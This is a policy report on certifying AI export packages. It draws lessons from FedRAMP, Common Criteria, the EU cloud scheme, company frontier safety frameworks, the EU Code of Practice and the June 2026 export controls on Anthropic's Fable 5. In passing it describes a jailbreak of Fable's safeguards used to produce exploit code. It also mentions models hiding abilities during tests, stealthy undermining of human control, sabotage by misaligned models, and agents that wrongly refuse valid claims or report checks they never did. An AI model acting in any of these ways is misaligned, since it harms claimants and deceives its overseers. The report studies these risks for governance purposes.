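In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that for almost a decade Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. To get around this, Microsoft employed "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who supervised the foreign engineers. ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the technical knowledge to tell what the engineers were doing.

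Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement. The following month ProPublica obtained the company's February 2025 security plan, a 125-page document that the department's IT agency had reviewed and accepted. About two-thirds of the way in, under the heading "Escorted Access", the plan stated that a screened operator would accompany anyone who had not passed screening. It didn't mention China or that some of those people were foreigners working abroad. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

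Microsoft told ProPublica that it had also hired an outside assessor, Kratos, for its initial FedRAMP and Defense Department reviews and for the later annual assessments. Microsoft had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos described its task as determining "if security controls are documented accurately". It did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors had known that the engineers could be foreign.

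The failure suggests that better inspection is not enough. The escorts were present, as the plan promised, so an assessor who sat in on a session would have seen the control working as described and would have discovered the problem only by asking where the engineer was. Today's stricter instructions to look past the documents might not have helped much. The health ministry could have the same problem if its supplier promised that a caseworker would review every refusal, because the supplier could keep that promise even if each caseworker had only 20 seconds per file.

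Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department work within days of the first report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review of the practice, and ProPublica reported plans for an audit in August. In September the department banned suppliers from using staff in China on its systems and told them to keep a digital record of any maintenance by foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). Congress added its own ban to the defense authorization act for 2026, which also contains the list of countries of concern that the AI exports program uses.

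The maintenance records seem the most useful of these measures, because they could expose problems that nobody has thought to prohibit. A ban on staff in China deals with the case that reporters found, but it might be narrower than the problem, since ProPublica established that Microsoft had used similar escorts in GCC, a cloud service for civilian agencies.

### Assessors and the companies that pay them

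Kratos worked for the company it assessed, as every FedRAMP assessor does. A former official of the General Services Administration compared this to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. A former Microsoft employee told ProPublica that Microsoft was paying for the outcome it wanted. Kratos "vehemently" denied that its assessments are for sale and pointed out that an independent industry group audits it for impartiality.

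The best evidence that the arrangement distorts what assessors report comes from another Microsoft product, GCC High, which handles some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. FedRAMP began reviewing it in April 2020 and asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypts data as it moves between servers. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two assessors Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted they could not get enough information from the company for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share privately any criticism they were unwilling to put in their official reports. Kratos says it stands by its official report, which recommended the product.

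The back channel got the information to the government, but relying on one is close to admitting that the formal reports are unreliable. Under the 2026 rules, the provider must include the assessor's findings in its package without changing their meaning, and the assessor must verify this. This protects findings once the assessor has written them down, but an assessor who fears losing a client can still leave something out.

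Alternatively, the scheme owner could collect a fee from every applicant and choose the assessor, so that strict firms would not lose business. That would take more staff than FedRAMP has, and it might slow down a program that has only recently become fast. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues want new payment models, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

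The review of GCC High lasted almost five years. Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation", and one of its officials complained that there was no standard for the diagrams FedRAMP wanted. In late 2024 the reviewers still reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved the product anyway, with a warning to agencies, largely because it was already in use across Washington. The rules had allowed agencies to deploy it during the review, and the Justice Department had done so since 2020.

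By the time FedRAMP had to decide, refusing authorization would have disrupted the agencies it was meant to protect. The AI exports program could face a similar problem if it adds behavioral tests only after ministries depend on the packages. Even a well-funded assessor would find it hard to recommend withdrawing an agent that processes a country's benefit claims.

### When one country accepts another's certificate

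Foreign governments don't automatically accept FedRAMP certificates, so the host would need separate approval to sell to those that run their own schemes. Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries would accept each other's certificates and the host would not have to repeat the work.

The best-known agreement of this kind in computer security is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which has about 30 member countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Some members issue certificates and the others only accept them. The bodies that issue certificates periodically check each other's work.

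The standard has seven assurance levels, which describe how thorough the evaluation was rather than how secure the product is. At level 2, a laboratory tests the product against its specification and basic design. At level 4, it also examines the detailed design and source code. Level 7 requires formal, mathematical verification of the design.

In 2014, members lowered the general limit for recognizing each other's certificates from level 4 to level 2. They still recognize certificates up to level 4 if the evaluation followed a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements and tests that experts from several countries agreed on for one type of product. Above these limits, each country decides whether to recognize a certificate. Members can also refuse a certificate that conflicts with their law, and may make their own arrangements for systems that protect classified information.

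Countries are least willing to accept each other's most thorough evaluations because a deeper evaluation depends more on the evaluator's judgment. Two laboratories running the same basic tests on the same firewall should get the same result, but two experts looking for weaknesses in its source code may look in different places. To accept the deeper evaluation, the importing country would have to trust the particular laboratory, and the stakes are usually higher for products that need such scrutiny. A shared profile eases the problem by specifying what both laboratories should test.

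Within the United States, FedRAMP similarly accepts, for Class A, recent evidence from other schemes, including SOC 2 Type II, a common type of audit report on a company's security controls. For the higher classes, it requires an assessment against its own rules.

Some behavioral tests of AI models could fit this pattern. If several countries agreed on a test for whether an agent claims to have done checks it never did, an American laboratory could run the test and the ministry could accept the result. A test for wrongful refusals would have to use the country's own language, benefit rules and medical forms, so the importer would still have to do most of that work.

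### The dispute over the EU cloud scheme

European countries have gone further in recognizing each other's certificates. Under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, a certificate from an EU scheme is valid in every member state. The EU's Common Criteria scheme has applied since February 2025. The scheme for cloud services, EUCS, has had problems almost from the start.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published the first draft in December 2020. Like other schemes under the act, it had three levels: basic, substantial and high. Later drafts added sovereignty requirements for the most sensitive uses. A provider would have needed its headquarters in the EU and protection from the laws of countries outside the EU. This would have excluded the big American cloud companies unless they worked through a European partner.

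France was the strongest supporter. Its national scheme, SecNumCloud, already limits a single non-EU shareholder to 24 percent of a provider and all non-EU shareholders together to 39 percent. The French argument is based on a real gap in technical certification. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American provider to hand over data stored in Europe. Encryption doesn't prevent this if the provider holds the keys, and an audit of the provider's controls would find no fault, because the provider would be obeying US law.

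Opponents, including the Netherlands, several other member states and American industry, saw protectionism disguised as a security standard. They also worried that public bodies would lose access to some of the most capable and best-defended services. A provider's ownership doesn't show how well it protects its customers from criminals.

A March 2024 draft replaced the sovereignty requirements with disclosures about where providers keep data and which laws apply to them. Airbus, Orange, Deutsche Telekom and other European companies protested, and the scheme stalled again. The European Commission had still not adopted the scheme in January 2026, when it proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act. The revision would deal with non-technical risks, such as a supplier's ties to a hostile government, in a separate framework for supply chains. It needs the approval of the European Parliament and the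 member states.

It seems right to assess security and sovereignty separately. If one certificate covers both, a buyer can't tell whether a provider failed because its defenses were poor or because its shareholders were American. The ministry has reason to care about both. It could ask any competent assessor for evidence of the host's security, and decide for itself which governments it is willing to depend on.

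National ownership rules need not exclude American packages completely. S3NS, which the French company Thales controls, runs Google's cloud technology and obtained the SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025. The American exports program applies its strict ownership test to the model, while the French rules apply to the cloud provider, so a consortium could in principle satisfy both by running an American model on a cloud like S3NS's.

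### What carries over to model behavior

FedRAMP's treatment of scope would be easy to adopt. The *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) require providers to publish a detailed list of the services that a certificate covers, and since November 2026 the FedRAMP marketplace has shown which outside services each product relies on and whether those have certificates too. An equivalent entry for the claims agent would name the model version, the host, the languages tested and the databases the agent may change. A ministry official could then quickly see that nobody had tested the agent in the national language.

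Surveillance also carries over to AI packages. Suppose an automated system gives the agent 1,000 new valid claims a day, and the agent normally refuses 0.3 percent, or about three. If an update raises the rate to 1 percent, the agent will refuse about ten. An alarm set at eight refusals would go off on about 78 percent of days after the update, compared with about 1 percent of days, or roughly four a year, without any change. Finding the claims is the expensive part because experts have to confirm that each one is valid, and the tests lose their value if the developer trains on them or the agent learns to recognize them.

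A scheme for certifying behavior would need different categories from FedRAMP's for notice of changes. A new model under an existing service should probably count as transformative, which under FedRAMP's timetable would give the ministry about six weeks to run its own tests. Developers would object that six weeks is a long time to keep using an inferior model. FedRAMP's emergency exception, which lets a provider make a change at once and supply the paperwork later, would at least keep the rule from delaying urgent security fixes.

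GCC High shows that the power to withdraw certification, though simple to write into the rules, can be hard to use. Since July 2026, FedRAMP's marketplace has used milder measures, showing whether a product is in remediation or under a corrective action plan. Similar flags for AI agents would let a certifier warn buyers without cutting off anyone's access. For withdrawal to be a realistic option, a ministry would also have to keep enough caseworkers to process claims by hand for a while.

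A fixed list of controls transfers less well. The 323 controls in the old moderate baseline suited both an email service and a payroll system, because both need managed accounts and tested backups. What counts as good behavior depends much more on the job. A claims agent should refuse an invalid claim, but a model that helps patients write appeals should not refuse just because an appeal is weak. Some requirements, such as honesty about completed work, apply almost everywhere, but each use would need its own tests, and testers would have to add more as they found new kinds of failure.

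FedRAMP's three-year cycle for Rev5 controls also depends on the assumption that a control that has passed will keep working until someone changes it. This is reasonable for a firewall, where a log should show if an engineer has altered the rules. The claims agent, however, can start making mistakes if Parliament amends the benefit rules or hospitals introduce a new form that it misreads. Its model and configuration would be unchanged, so the log would show nothing unusual.

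## Company safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice

Some of the evidence that a behavioral certificate would need already exists. The leading AI developers publish rules for testing their models for dangerous capabilities, and those that sell in the European Union also report to the European Commission on the risks of their most capable models. The easiest way to cover behavior in an export certificate would be to accept these documents as they are.

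### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy linking levels of dangerous capability to the protections it will apply. The developer names a risk, sets a capability threshold, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

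Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. Nobody can test this directly, because someone would have to make the weapon. Developers have to use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work, exercises in which experts plan a project with the model's help, and comparisons between novices with and without access to it. They must then judge what the results imply about a real attacker.

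When test results are unclear, companies sometimes act as if the model had reached the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices.

At this threshold Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. It also promises to control access for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, pay outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and protect the weights from theft. It expects these measures to work but does not guarantee that they will, because attackers keep adapting.

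### Thresholds at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best-known frameworks. The table summarizes their thresholds for four risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. "High" calls for safeguards before release, and "Critical" also calls for them during development.

| Risk | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
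| Biological weapons | Helps people with basic training use known types of weapon; separately, replaces the rare experts needed for new ones | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create highly dangerous new ones | Helps groups with low or medium resources enough to add severe harm |
| Cyberattack | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm |
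| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles its pace | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or AI could replace any of Google's AI research teams |
| Loss of control | Models with sensitive access could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | No threshold; research into related abilities such as self-replication | Might be able to undermine human control by stealth |

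The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries date from 2025. Companies revise these policies often, so a certifier would have to check for later versions.

The frameworks differ most on cyberattacks. Anthropic tests for hacking skills and restricts what most customers can do with them. In June 2026 it described Claude Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks. But a hacking test result that could trigger a commitment at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would trigger none under Anthropic's framework. If a developer's framework had no threshold for hacking, a certificate stating that a model was "below all thresholds in its developer's framework" would give the health ministry no information about whether someone with a staff login could use the model to attack the hospital network.

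The companies also measure the same risk differently. To explain what it means by doubling AI progress, Anthropic supposes that more computing power and better algorithms normally improve AI by a factor of 9 in a year. At double the pace, two years of progress fit into one, and the factor becomes 9 × 9 = 81. OpenAI's Critical level corresponds to about five times the 2024 pace, which would be 9⁵, or about 59,000, with the same starting figure. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which also has a lower threshold for the same risk, but it shows that two companies can both have "tested for automated AI research" against very different thresholds.

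None of these thresholds would cover the failure the ministry is most likely to see, a claims agent that wrongly refuses thousands of patients. This would do serious harm, but Anthropic's framework is about catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic says it addresses other harms through its usage policy and other research.

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

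At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (an employee in charge of the policy) decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, only if their case relies heavily on the argument that other developers impose similar risks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind leaves these decisions to internal governance bodies. None of the three companies needs a regulator or outside assessor to agree that a model is below a threshold.

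The companies can also rewrite their rules. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some changes tightened the policy, such as one in April that let the trust request an outside review of the company's risk reports.

The most important change concerned pauses. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, reasoning that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. It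 still promises to delay a highly capable model in some cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

The argument about competitors is serious, and a promise that a company would break under pressure isn't worth much to a buyer. But a foreign ministry needs to know how its supplier will behave when competition is fierce, which is when the new commitment to delay is weakest. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

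Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to apply a rule that the company itself interprets. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors held overall progress at its old pace. The company wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". In its August risk report, it put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called an overall factor above two plausible in the private version, and that the nonprofit evaluator METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

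In early November Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. It found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A certificate that reduced Anthropic's August judgment to a single word such as "passed" would have hidden this disagreement.

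### The biology judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's November 2026 decision on biological weapons shows how a company applies a threshold. Anthropic's lower level is CB-1 and its higher level is CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team developing a new weapon could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic revised the wording of CB-2 in May 2026 to match the danger it had in mind more closely.

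Anthropic's confidence that its models were below CB-2 had already weakened. In June it called the judgment on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

The company had expert teams work with Mythos 5.2 on two problems, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the model's system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of the 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have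 completed the task in the available 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. However, no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2. The feasibility scores support this decision, because working faster does not help a team whose plan is unworkable. The participants' own estimates are weaker evidence either way, since people are often poor judges of what they could have done without a tool. A second group of experts working without the model would have provided better evidence.

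Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have led to a different one. He expects each new model to do slightly better until one overcomes the remaining weaknesses, and he doubts that this method will give advance warning. Unless the company says before the exercise how it will interpret the results, an outside assessor can check the figures but not whether the company changed the threshold to fit them.

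In October 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, arguing that predefined tests can miss new risks or raise an alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A certifier could let the company choose its tests but require it to write down, before each one, which result would change its conclusion. For the biology exercise, that result might have been a single plan that the graders rated 6 out of 10 or higher.

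The safeguards that follow from such a decision depend on the customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic deliberately set its safeguards to block almost all questions about biology. Such safeguards could obstruct a health ministry's agent, which routinely has to read about infections. A certificate would therefore have to name the product, the safeguards in force and any exemptions the ministry had obtained, because "the model" alone would be ambiguous.

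### What the EU Code adds

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", risks that could affect the European market or society on a large scale. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to general-purpose models more widely, while its Safety and Security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) points out that developers of open-source models are not exempt from the systemic risk rules.

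Signatories have to consider four risks for every such model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the deliberate distortion of people's beliefs or behavior on a large scale.

Signatories to the Code also have to look for other systemic risks that their model might create. The Code covers cyberattacks even for a company whose own framework has no threshold for them. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its scaling policy and says that it uses separate documents where the law requires more than the policy covers. A certifier who accepted "the developer's framework" would therefore have to specify which one.

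The chapter turns the four steps of a company framework into duties. Signatories must describe in advance how they will identify, analyze and judge risks. They must complete this framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, give an unredacted copy to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, and review it at least once a year.

#### Evaluations and outside evaluators

The required evaluations must be at least state of the art. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, they should examine a model's capabilities, propensities, "affordances" (what the model can reach and use, such as tools) and effects. Testers must also make a real effort to bring out the model's full abilities, including any it might conceal during a test. A developer that tested a model without the tools customers will give it could easily get a falsely reassuring result.

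Independent evaluators must also test most new models for systemic risks. The Code exempts a developer only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has searched early and publicly for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the developer must give suitable outside evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers).

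#### Risk acceptance criteria

Before release, the developer must decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable, using criteria it has set itself. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers, usually by capability, including at least one that none of its models has reached. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail.

A developer might consider hacking risk unacceptable once a model succeeds in 60 percent of a set of simulated attacks, and set a safety margin of 10 points. A model that succeeds in 54 percent would be below the unacceptable tier but inside the margin, so the developer would have to improve its safeguards and assess the model again before releasing it. For a model already on sale, the measures could include restricting or recalling it.

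The criteria are clearer than a general promise to be careful, but the Code doesn't set the figures of 60 percent and 10 points. A competitor could choose 80 percent and 5 points, justify its choice in writing, and sell a model that the first developer would have withheld.

#### The Model Report

For each model, the developer sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must describe the model and its expected uses, document the tests and safeguards, and explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, and include any reports from outside evaluators.

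The developer must describe how it intends the model to operate, a requirement that goes further than most company frameworks. The description must include the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritize conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions the developer gives it). Much of this may be a link to the company's model specification, which an assessor needs to interpret propensity evaluations.

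A developer should normally give the AI Office the report by the day of release. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it provides an interim version with its reasons for going ahead with the release.

The developer must update the report when it has grounds to believe that those reasons no longer hold. New abilities after further training, access to new tools, a different pattern of use, or a serious incident could provide such grounds. If the developer plans the change itself, it must finish the update before the changed model reaches the market. It must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or is at least as safe as another model the developer has already assessed.

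These rules suit AI models better than FedRAMP's notice periods do, because they depend on the model's risks rather than on where the customer's data goes. They still leave the developer to decide whether a change undermines its reasons. An update that made the ministry's agent refuse slightly more sickness claims would probably not affect any of the four systemic risks, so the developer could make it without updating the report.

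### Signatories and enforcement

The Commission's first list of the Code's signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in another way.

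Refusing to sign the Code of Practice doesn't make a developer's model illegal or unsafe, and an export certificate that required a signature would exclude some American developers merely for not signing. The certificate could allow equivalent evidence instead, but someone would then have to decide what counts as equivalent.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

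As of December 2026, these powers are only four months old, so an exporter's customers have little basis for judging how thoroughly the AI Office checks a Model Report or how it would treat a developer whose safety margin was too small. Developers can sell their models after submitting reports, without waiting for a decision, so the AI Office's possession of a report doesn't mean it has approved the model.

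### Accepting the documents as they are

The proposal's strength is that it would cost exporters almost nothing. Microsoft and IBM, which lead consortia in the American exports program, have signed the Code. A developer that sells a systemic-risk model in Europe has already paid for the evaluations and written the report. The program could treat that report the way it already treats comparable security frameworks from the buyer's market.

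An American certifier or a ministry outside Europe has no right to see the full Model Report, which is a practical obstacle to relying on it. The developer sends the report to the AI Office and must publish a summary only if doing so would help to assess or reduce systemic risks. Firms that build on the model can request technical documentation under the transparency chapter, and the developer must supply it within 14 days, but this documentation reveals less than the report. A certifier that accepted the report without reading it would be certifying only that the report existed.

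Even with access, it would be relying on companies' judgments of themselves. These judgments have some value. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's best performance, an admission it could have avoided (Anthropic 2026). But METR's reviews suggest that an outside reader finds problems that the company has missed or weighs differently. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had drawn on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the risk.

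The terms of such reviews also matter. Before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested the model under an unpaid agreement and concluded that it probably could not fully automate AI research. METR drafted the summary and Anthropic could edit it, but METR had to approve the final text. For its deeper investigation that autumn, METR saw extensive internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

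This is a reasonable commercial concern, and METR was at least able to disclose that it had happened. But a foreign buyer then has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a favorable answer, but most buyers could not check the answer themselves. Qiao and colleagues studied 24 countries and found that most were weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. A certifier could help by reading the full evidence under a duty of confidentiality and publishing its own conclusion.

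Companies' different thresholds are a smaller problem than they seem if the certificate reports the specific finding instead of just a pass. It could state that a model reached OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks, or that Anthropic judged another model to be below CB-2 on a given date. A ministry might not understand every term, but its advisers could compare the definitions. A common threshold would be easier to use, but the exporting government would have to choose one and defend it.

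The documents' greatest weakness is that they describe the developer's model, not the package, which the host, the integrator and the ministry can all change. Even the developer's analysis of misbehavior may focus on a different setting. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, much of the argument about misaligned models concerns their use inside Anthropic, where they could interfere with research or with the training of later models. The company considers catastrophic harm from customers' use less likely. That is a sensible priority for catastrophic risks, but it means the analysis largely omits benefit claims.

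European law only partly fills the gap. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a firm that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model, the integrator could use almost 10²⁶ more, ten times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, before it had to write its own Model Report. Adapting a model to the national language would normally take a tiny fraction of that. The developer might not know about the adaptation if the integrator worked on its own copy of the weights.

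A Model Report could reasonably serve as evidence about the four systemic risks for an export certificate, as long as the assessor had read the whole report and the package contained the version of the model it described. The ministry would still need a separate test of the finished agent.

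## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Under company frameworks, the developer decides whether a model is safe enough to sell. In June 2026 the US government overrode one of those decisions. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred the company from providing them to foreigners. The department had published no standard that the models failed to meet. The controls lasted 18 days.

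### From launch to worldwide suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Like the later 5.2 pair, they are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend software and infrastructure.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Customers of the big cloud platforms also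 lost access to Fable. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the legal duty fell on the model's supplier, whichever platform delivered it.

The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the letter's legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both uses were new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A lawyer checking the published rules on June 11 would probably have told the health ministry that its access to Fable needed no license.

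### The dispute over the weakness

The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had used the model to find software flaws and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them.

According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the report convinced officials that dangerous jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards) would soon follow. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave a further reason, saying that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior official who said the company's handling of the problem had damaged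 the government's trust.

Anthropic considered the weakness minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It argued that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to every developer, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's later tests supported its view of the weakness, because every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

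Anthropic has the better evidence about the specific weakness that was reported. If attackers can get the same help from a weaker model such as Haiku, withdrawing Fable doesn't deprive them of it. But officials seem to have been worried about what the report implied. Researchers had found a way past the safeguards within days of the launch, and a more serious bypass might expose abilities that Haiku lacks. Anthropic itself expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of dangerous abilities.

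Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. In March, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the controls as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited them by advertising how dangerous its models were. Without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether officials would have treated another company the same way.

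### How the models came back

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but a government can vet a small group of known organizations much more easily than it can vet Fable's users. The same reasoning could help buyers of export packages such as health ministries, which are easy to identify.

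OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on the same day, at the government's request. It got clearance for a broad launch in July.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models were available again on July 1, though Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its international partners. The company had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding.

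Little is public about what Commerce required. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes Lutnick's June 26 letter, which credits Anthropic with "significant progress" in addressing the risks, but reports that it was unclear what steps the company had to take. On June 30 Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Neither that statement nor the quoted parts of the letter name a test that Fable passed or a condition for keeping it on sale.

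The detailed commitments are in Anthropic's own post of June 30. The company promised to:

- give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share new safeguards for independent testing;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
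- work toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

These are promises about the US government. None of them obliges Anthropic to warn a foreign customer about a weakness or an impending suspension.

The post also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is good news about Fable but awkward for anyone designing a certificate, because Commerce's own evaluators later praised safeguards that the department had found inadequate on June 12.

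### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, intended to give the government an early look at such models. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model reaches the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".

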